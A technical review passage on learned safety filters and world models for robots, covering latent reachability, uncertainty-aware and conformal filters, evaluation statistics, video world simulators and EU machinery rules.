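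### Learning the value inside a world model

Bastani's shield needs equations of motion, which are not available for tasks involving, for example, sweets sliding out of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) showed how to learn a safety value from images instead, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They train a world model on recorded runs, and a classifier that detects failures in the world model's latent states. The classifier's score is the margin l. Reinforcement learning then produces the value function and the fallback policy together, using only rollouts simulated in the world model, so the robot does not risk further accidents during this step.

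For the simulated car, each imagined rollout starts from a recorded observation and lasts only 25 steps, because longer ones drift away from the world model's training data. The value function can still cover longer periods, because training compares its estimate for each state with its estimate for the next. Information about a failure gradually spreads backwards from one rollout to another this way, and so do errors in the estimates.

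The car drives at a constant 1 m/s and must steer around a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. With only three state variables, the researchers could compute the exact safety value on a grid and use it to check two learned filters. One received the true state and equations of motion, and the other received images and the car's heading. The image filter was more cautious. It classified 1.4% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the true-state filter, but it also rejected 2.7% of safe states, compared with 1%.

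They also tested the fallback policies from 250 starting states in which a perfect driver can avoid the obstacle. The image-based policy kept the car safe in 240 of these tests, and the policy with access to the true state did so in 246. Learning from images therefore reduced safety only slightly in this simple task. Still, the image-based fallback crashed in ten cases where a crash was avoidable, so a positive value from a learned function does not prove that the fallback will keep the car safe.

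A second simulation shows the difference between recognising a failure and predicting one. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recorded run, the failure classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

On a physical Franka arm, the task was to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The 1,300 training runs consisted of 1,000 with random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills. To get a reliably careless controller, the researchers trained one on demonstrations with a bag whose inside they had sealed. On an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not increase spills by a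 careful controller, which spilled one sweet in one run both with and without it.

These results exclude runs in which the arm missed the bag, and 15 runs is a small sample, but a reduction this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder encoded the bags similarly, but the world model had never learned how the stiffer ones move.

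### When the world model is wrong

The M&M's test points to the main weakness of latent safety filters, which is that they predict the future with a world model that may be wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, for example, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data from a car that had never driven into one of two forbidden areas. When the imagined car entered that area, the model instantly moved it to a safe place.

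Searching for the safest action favours underestimates of risk, just as picking the plan with the lowest predicted risk does. The fallback policy can therefore learn to steer into situations where the model's predictions are least accurate.

Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

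### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

UNISafe, the method of Seo and colleagues, adds unfamiliarity to the definition of failure. Several small networks predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution. The uncertainty score is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is a type of entropy, a measure of spread. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the outcome is random but the networks know how random. If each predicts a different narrow range, u is large, because they lack data.

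The filter uses the margin min{l(z), κ(ε − u)}, where u is the uncertainty, ε is the maximum permitted uncertainty and κ is a scaling factor. If l = 0.5, ε = 1, κ = 1 and u = 1.3, the margin is −0.3, so the state counts as a failure even though its positive l makes it look safe. Because the value function is trained on this margin, the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations before reaching them.

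The score applies to a state and an action together rather than to the predicted next state. This matters in the jumping car example, where the predicted state looks familiar but the transition is impossible. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on held-out runs like those in training. This limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones.

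### Measuring how wrong the model has been

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, as they did for the car in the slippery zone in *When World Models Lie*. Cao and Bansal trained the car's world model on 1,500 runs without the zone. The zone did not change how the images looked or which actions were available, so the networks' disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

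Another method, ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), failed in the same test. It raises its threshold when the value function differs from its training target. Both come from the same wrong world model, and neither indicated danger for several steps after the car entered the zone.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows next. The error at step t is

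eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖,

the distance between the latent state encoded from the new image and the one predicted a step earlier. The adaptive conformal rule turns recent errors into a radius, up to a maximum taken from calibration runs. The filter then searches all latent states within this radius of the next predicted state and uses the lowest value it finds. If the predicted state has a value of 0.4 but a state within the radius has −0.1, the filter acts on −0.1. In the slippery zone, the radius grew with the errors, and the filter steered the car away in time.

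This correction starts only after the model has made a visible error, which is too late if the first error is the accident. It also changes only the state from which the filter evaluates future safety. The value function stays the same and still assumes normal grip for the rest of the drive.

The formal guarantee is also weak. It bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the settings for a simulated arm, there is a 95% chance that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.30 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, which is 47% for a run of 100 steps. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter intervenes.

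The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures of the methods they compared, with a similar success rate. They then delayed the images or gave the world model the wrong time step. Under these changes, their filter completed the task most often. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled before finishing the task because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the fallback policy.

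A physical arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failing runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When the images arrived ten steps (about 0.7 seconds) late, the best of the other filters rescued half as many runs as the new one.

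Replays make the comparison fair because every filter receives the same proposed actions. But a replay does not react to an intervention as a real controller would, so this test could not show whether UNISafe would stall on the physical arm too. The search takes 40 milliseconds per step, which fits within the 67 milliseconds available. The other filters take about 18.

### Preparing for bad luck

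A world model can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad decision. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Depending on how much oil is on the spatula, the same movement can serve the egg properly or flip it over. If a movement has a value of 0.6 in 80% of cases and −0.5 in the other 20%, the average is 0.38, and an ordinary latent filter allows the movement.

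Their method, LUCID, trains a second network against the fallback policy. This network shifts the world model's predictions towards the worst outcome, so the value becomes

V(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ min V(z′) },

where the inner minimum covers all plausible outcomes of action a. In practice, the network changes the predicted distribution, and V(z′) is the average under the changed one. The difficulty lies in deciding what is plausible. In a latent space, a small shift can correspond to something physically impossible, such as an egg jumping off a spatula that isn't moving. LUCID therefore sets two limits. The shifted distribution has to stay close to the original one, measured by the same divergence that the world model's training uses, and the resulting states have to resemble states from the training data. Conformal prediction on held-out runs sets both limits.

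Seo and Bajcsy tested LUCID on a simulated car whose steering could reverse at random, a case where the correct answer can be computed. LUCID missed 4.6% of the unsafe states, compared with 13% for the ordinary filter, but its false-alarm rate was 3.7%, compared with the ordinary filter's 0.6%. False alarms rose to 38% when they removed the requirement that states resemble the training data, and to 79% when they instead measured closeness by plain distance in the latent space.

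The last figure is a reason for caution about Cao and Bansal's filter, which also searches within a plain distance. The comparison is not direct, because their filter searches only while the robot is running and shrinks the search radius when the predictions are good.

In a test where a physical arm served an imitation egg, the researchers varied the spatula's friction by covering it with different tapes. Modelling the disturbances lowered the failure rate from 44% to 13%. It also helped in a simulated pouring task with fixed physics, where the only uncertainty came from what the cameras and the world model missed. However, LUCID can prepare only for outcomes that the world model has learned to represent. It would have covered a slippery zone if the training runs had included slippery zones, whereas Cao and Bansal's method can react to one that nobody anticipated. The two approaches could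 complement each other, but neither paper compares them.

### Filters for new rules, planned paths and whole controllers

The filters above have a fixed definition of failure, and changing it means training a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure with an image while the robot is in use. For a robot that sweeps objects across a table, the image might show them in a forbidden corner. The margin depends on how similar the current latent state is to that image, and a conformal threshold determines how much similarity counts as failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the failure image.

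In a simulated driving task, this flexible filter kept the car safe for 92% of the safe starting states, about the same as a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. On the physical sweeping robot, it also recognised a forbidden region that lay between the regions covered by three fixed filters, all of which missed it. The flexible filter needs labels, such as object positions, that show which images are similar in the relevant way, and it works only for constraints that resemble its training images.

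*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) also uses a shield, but checks a whole planned path rather than one action. A world model predicts the effects of the plan, and a small network translates the predicted latent states into positions and angles. For each of 1,000 held-out runs, the method records the largest scaled error along the path, much as functional conformal prediction does for a monitor's scores. It uses these errors to compute a bound, which defines a tube of possible positions around a new path. The shield keeps the longest initial part of the plan from which the vehicle could still stop with its entire tube clear of obstacles.

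Tubes are especially useful for a tractor with a trailer, because a small error in the angle between them can swing the trailer into a neighbouring space. The shielded vehicle had no violations in 288 simulated parking trials across three environments, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers one plan carried out without replanning and assumes an accurate map of stationary obstacles. It also assumes that the chosen plan resembles the calibration plans, although the planner selects it from hundreds of candidates.

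A controller that has learned a filter's restrictions may not need the filter at run time. *BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) trains a controller with a barrier condition, which limits how quickly the robot may approach danger. The condition applies to every step of a six-step forecast. During training, an optimiser computes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition, and the controller learns to imitate that correction.

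In simulation, a car with this controller avoided all obstacles in 98% of episodes and safely reached its goal in 94%, about the same as a conventional planner that knows the equations of motion. The controller took about 5 microseconds per step and the planner 9 milliseconds. The robots used laser distance sensors and knew their own state, so the experiment does not show that the method would work from camera images. The robot has no separate check to catch the controller's mistakes, and a new controller has to learn the restrictions again.

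### Failures prevented and tasks left unfinished

For each of three simulated tasks, the table shows the failure rate and how often the task was left unfinished. Both measures are needed because a filter could prevent every failure the robot could cause by never letting it move. The risk-limit filter estimates the probability of a violation and intervenes when that probability exceeds a chosen limit.

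| Task | Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block (Nakamura and colleagues) | None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| | Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| | Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| | Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Pouring, controller trained by reinforcement (Seo and Bajcsy) | None | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| | Ordinary latent filter | 45% | 54% | 1% |
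| | LUCID | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| | LUCID without the familiarity limit | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| Pouring, controller trained by imitation (Seo and Bajcsy) | None | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| | Ordinary latent filter | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| | LUCID | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| | LUCID without the familiarity limit | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Parking a tractor and trailer (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues) | None | 60.4% | 34.4% | 5.2% |
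| | JEPA-Shield | 82.3% | 0% | 17.7% |

In each task, the best filter raised the success rate and lowered the failure rate, because some runs that would have failed went on to succeed. Stricter filters had a much worse trade-off between preventing failures and finishing tasks. Halving the limit of the risk-limit filter prevented six more failures per hundred runs but left 66 more tasks unfinished.

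For the imitation-trained controller, removing the familiarity limit from LUCID prevented 13 more failures per hundred runs but left 76 more runs unfinished. This is worthwhile only if a failure is at least about six times as bad as an unfinished task, and even then, switching the robot off is better if it completes no tasks.

With the other pouring controller, the filter without the familiarity limit did worse than LUCID in every respect, completing no tasks and failing more than twice as often. If the model predicts that nearly every action will lead to failure, good and bad actions have almost the same value, so the fallback policy has little basis for choosing between them.

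Some tasks go unfinished because of the controller rather than the filter. Cao and Bansal found that their filter often moved the arm back to a safe position from which the controller could not continue. The controller had never trained on such interruptions, and adding these positions to its training data might recover some of the lost tasks without allowing more failures, but they did not test this.

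## Testing a safety predictor before relying on it

A test should show how a safety predictor performs on runs that were not used to develop it, and whether the robot fails less often when it acts on the alarms. The engineer has to plan the test before looking at any results, because choosing the threshold, horizon or metric afterwards can make a weak predictor look good.

### Keeping whole runs together

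The engineer first divides the recorded runs into training, calibration and test sets, keeping all the frames of a run in the same set. If the engineer instead assigned a random 80% of the race car's frames to training and tested on the rest, about 96% of the test frames would have a training frame 0.05 seconds before or after them. A program could then label each test frame by copying the label of the most similar training image. If each unsafe incident lasts 20 frames, this program would miss only about 5% of the unsafe test frames, mostly at the start or end of an incident, even though it would have no suitable label to copy on a new track.

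Different runs can also be nearly identical. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,989 recordings of robot arms. They kept the test runs out of the training data and merged near-duplicate recordings.

The right way to split the data depends on what the engineer wants to show. To support a claim about new tracks, the engineer has to keep the test tracks out of both training and calibration. Mao and colleagues did the same with faults on the Donkey Car, where darkness, blur, faulty steering and latency appeared only in the test data.

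### Fixing the threshold in advance

Next, the engineer sets the alarm threshold on the calibration runs and records it, along with the unsafe event, the horizon and the conditions to report. Trying several thresholds on the test runs and reporting the best one inflates the result. For example, a monitor whose scores are pure noise has a true balanced accuracy of 0.5 at every threshold. In a test with 20 failed and 20 successful runs, its best threshold will score 0.59 on average, and still 0.56 with 50 runs of each kind.

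Zhang and colleagues chose Foresight's false-alarm target in a similar way, picking from 15 candidates (significance levels) the one with the highest balanced accuracy over three rounds of cross-validation. Each round holds out a third of the runs as the test set, so they appear to have chosen the target using the same results that the paper reports. The earlier monitors in the comparison had the same advantage, so the ranking is more reliable than the accuracy figures. The best target also differed between benchmarks, so an engineer with a new robot would not know which to use. The engineer can instead choose the target on separate validation runs and then use the test set once.

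### Reporting both kinds of error

The main result should be the share of hazards missed at a stated false-alarm rate, with separate figures for each horizon, condition and type of hazard. Many summary scores change with the share of failures in the test set, even when the monitor doesn't. For example, a monitor that detects 78% of failures and raises a false alarm in 22% of successful runs has the same balanced accuracy as Foresight on BEHAVIOR-1K. The table compares this monitor's scores when runs are split evenly between failures and successes, as in that test, with its scores on a robot that rarely fails.

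| Share of runs that fail | Balanced accuracy | Alarms that are real | F1, failure as the positive class | F1, success as the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 1% | 0.78 | 3.5% | 7% | 88% |

Balanced accuracy does not depend on the share of failures, and it can reveal that a predictor is weak even when its plain accuracy is high. In the wax experiment of Kim and colleagues, the colour camera's accuracy was 87%, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%. However, balanced accuracy gives missed hazards and false alarms equal weight, even though the two are equally serious for few robots.

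The maze filter missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those involving the block, a weakness that separate figures for each type of hazard would have revealed. The test also needs enough hazards of each type. If it contains only ten block hazards, a filter that misses 15% of them on average still has a 20% chance of catching all ten. With 20 block hazards, the chance of catching them all falls to 4%.

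### Why the highest score in a run misleads

Many studies, including one by Zhang and colleagues, reduce each run to its highest risk score and compute the AUROC from these maxima. If an arm drops a cup at step 80 and the score first rises at step 300, the run still counts in the monitor's favour. The maximum also tends to grow with the length of the run, and in many tests failing runs last longer because they continue until the time limit, while successful runs end as soon as the robot succeeds.

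Suppose a monitor's scores are independent random numbers from the same distribution, and each run is judged by its highest score. If successful runs take 250 steps and failed runs take 500, a failed run will have a higher maximum than a successful one two times out of three, so this useless monitor has an AUROC of 0.67. Comparing runs at the same step removes the effect of run length, and discarding everything after the failure starts prevents the monitor from getting credit for detecting a failure already under way.

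Judging a monitor by its highest score in each run can also make it look worse than it is. When Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on runs of π₀-FAST and tested it on OpenVLA, the AUROC was 0.64 but the balanced accuracy was 0.90. No constant threshold on the highest scores could produce both numbers. A threshold with detection rate D and false-alarm rate A implies an AUROC of at least D(1 − A), which is at least 0.80 if the balanced accuracy is 0.90. The numbers differ this much because Foresight's alarm uses a threshold that varies over the run, while the AUROC ignores when each score occurred. The error rates of the alarm that the robot will use are more informative than either number.

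### Counting only alarms that come in time

An alarm should count as a detection only if it leaves enough time for the planned response. The race car at 3 m/s needs 24 frames to stop if it brakes immediately, or 124 if a remote operator has to react first. Suppose a predictor raises an alarm for 95 of 100 hazards, but 30 of these alarms come fewer than 24 frames ahead. Even with immediate braking, it then misses 35% of hazards rather than 5%. If only ten alarms come at least 124 frames ahead, it misses 90% when an operator has to react first.

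The engineer should measure the predictor's response time on the robot's own computer. Foresight's world model takes about 183 milliseconds per prediction on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. A car at 3 m/s travels 55 cm in that time, and a computer small enough to fit on the car would probably take longer.

### Testing with interventions switched on

Recorded runs cannot show what happens when an alarm triggers an intervention, so the engineer also has to run the robot with and without interventions, from the same starting conditions and in random order. The engineer should report failures, unfinished tasks, and interventions in runs that would have gone well without them.

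The rule for ending a run can affect what the test measures. In the rice-pouring experiment, Kim and colleagues ended each run when the filter overrode the controller, so they measured how often the filter intervened but not whether the fallback then kept the rice in the bottle. In the wax experiment, a run ended after a safe lift or when the filter's own colour-only failure classifier detected overheating. A false detection could therefore have ended a run before the arm could lift the pan. The thermal camera could have provided an independent stopping rule.

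### How many runs a test needs

If a robot fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from ln 20, which is 2.996.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

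To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 runs, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 runs. If the engineer changes the controller, the predictor or the fallback, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

Small tests support much weaker claims than their success rates suggest. The filter with thermal images lifted the pan in 20 of 20 trials, and Kim and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 100%. Their interval is two-sided and uses a cautious approximation, so its lower end is below the 86% that follows from the table. The colour-only filter lifted the pan in three of 20 trials, with an interval of 4% to 39%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the filters clearly differ, even though neither success rate is precise.

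Doing 3,000 runs on physical robots would take about 120 human hours, based on the figure Ma, Wang and colleagues cite of 100 hours for 2,500 runs of OpenVLA. The runs also have to be independent. If a car completes 100 laps on each of 30 tracks, and the track largely determines whether it fails, the test is closer to 30 cases than 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% of tracks.

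To show that a predictor misses at most 2% of hazards, an engineer needs to test it on 149 hazards, and it has to catch them all. If a hazard occurs in 1% of runs, collecting that many takes about 15,000 runs.

### Searching for rare failures

In simulation, an engineer can produce rare conditions on purpose and then correct for how rare they are. Suppose a wet patch appears on 0.1% of laps, and the car crashes in 100 of 1,000 simulated laps with a patch. Wet patches cause a crash on 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% of all laps. An engineer who simulated ordinary laps instead would see only about one such crash in 10,000. The estimate depends on knowing how often wet patches occur and on simulating the tyres' grip correctly.

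Adaptive stress testing searches for combinations of events that nobody has listed. At every step, a search algorithm, often reinforcement learning, chooses disturbances such as pushes, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. Its reward is high if the robot fails and the disturbances are likely ones. If a push dₜ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a sequence of pushes loses

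Σ dₜ² / 2σ²

from its reward. Three pushes of 2σ lose 6, while a single push of 4σ loses 8. If both make a legged robot fall, the search prefers the three moderate pushes, which are about seven times as likely.

To test a safety predictor this way, the engineer can reward the search only for failures in which the predicted chance of staying safe remained high, so that it looks specifically for hazards the predictor missed. Each one it finds is useful for retraining, but the search does not estimate how often such hazards occur, and finding none does not prove that none exist.

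### Testing inside video world models

Conventional simulators need a physical model of every object, which is difficult to build for cloth, liquids or people. A video world model can instead generate the camera images that would follow the robot's actions. Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 to do this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The model takes the current images from four cameras and the robot's next poses, and generates the next images. The policy uses these to choose its next actions, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the task succeeded.

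The researchers compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, covering eight versions of a VLA policy and five tasks. The model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The researchers also used an image editor to create unfamiliar scenes. For one policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to handle would reduce success the most, and that a new background would reduce it more than extra objects on the table.

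Edited scenes can also reveal unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one generated run, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. Both behaviours recurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props. They give examples rather than rates, so we don't know how many hazards the search missed or how many generated hazards would not occur in reality. The model also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

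Success rates in several world models from 2026 correlate closely with results on real robots. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight policies in 30-second generated runs and found a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-robot results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, but its world model received each policy's action sequence, so the policies did not react to the generated images. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88.

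A high correlation means that the predicted rates lie close to a straight line when plotted against the real ones, but the line can be in the wrong place. For *ProWorld*, the fitted line is

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points,

so a policy that succeeds in 10% of real runs would get a predicted rate of about 19%. *ViTacWorld* (2026) has the opposite error, underestimating success by 9 points on average and by 26 in the worst case. An engineer therefore cannot apply one standard correction to all world models.

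Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates, and they are largest for weak policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) points out that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can still overestimate a policy's success when the policy departs from those demonstrations. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that an earlier type of model showed tasks being completed even after the robot had failed to grasp the object. The training method in *DreamTrue* reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator.

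A world model can also predict the right success rate but the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator. It measured how well each model reproduced the differences between five policies in the stage at which they failed, such as grasping or placing an object. The correlation with the simulator's results was between −0.12 and 0.10 for the world models, and 0.90 for a second run of the simulator. In one block-sorting task, 66% of a policy's simulator runs failed while grasping the small block and 16% while placing it. In one world model, these shares were 6% and 46%.

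In a test on 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply, world models underestimated the change in 95% of comparisons. Rotating a bottle by a further 20 degrees, for example, cut one policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. A safety predictor most needs testing on sudden changes like these. *PlayWorld* reports a better match with real failure types for several policies, but it does not test sudden changes between similar scenes.

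Longer runs and automatic grading add further errors. Ma, Wang and colleagues found that general video models often began plausibly but lost track of objects and viewpoints over 40 seconds. Some common measures of video consistency even gave better scores to a still video, which would never show a crash. The team also trained a vision-language model to grade the videos on a four-point scale, and its grade matched the human grade 87.8% of the time. If a robot fails in 0.1% of runs, even a grader that wrongly marks only 1% of successful runs as failures would report far more false failures than real ones.

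Wang and colleagues add that a simulated test gives stronger evidence when the evaluator is more independent of the system under test. If a safety predictor and its test use the same world model, both may miss the same hazard. An engineer can use a separate world model to find candidate hazards, then recreate them with props or in a conventional simulator. The final error rates should still be measured on the real robot.

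### European rules for learned safety functions

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers. Ståhl and Romani explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) that a 2026 reform called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery and its AI safety components from the high-risk rules that apply directly under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. A manufacturer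 can prepare for such a case by storing the camera images, predictions and alarms from every run, which would help investigators find out whether the sensors or the predictor failed.
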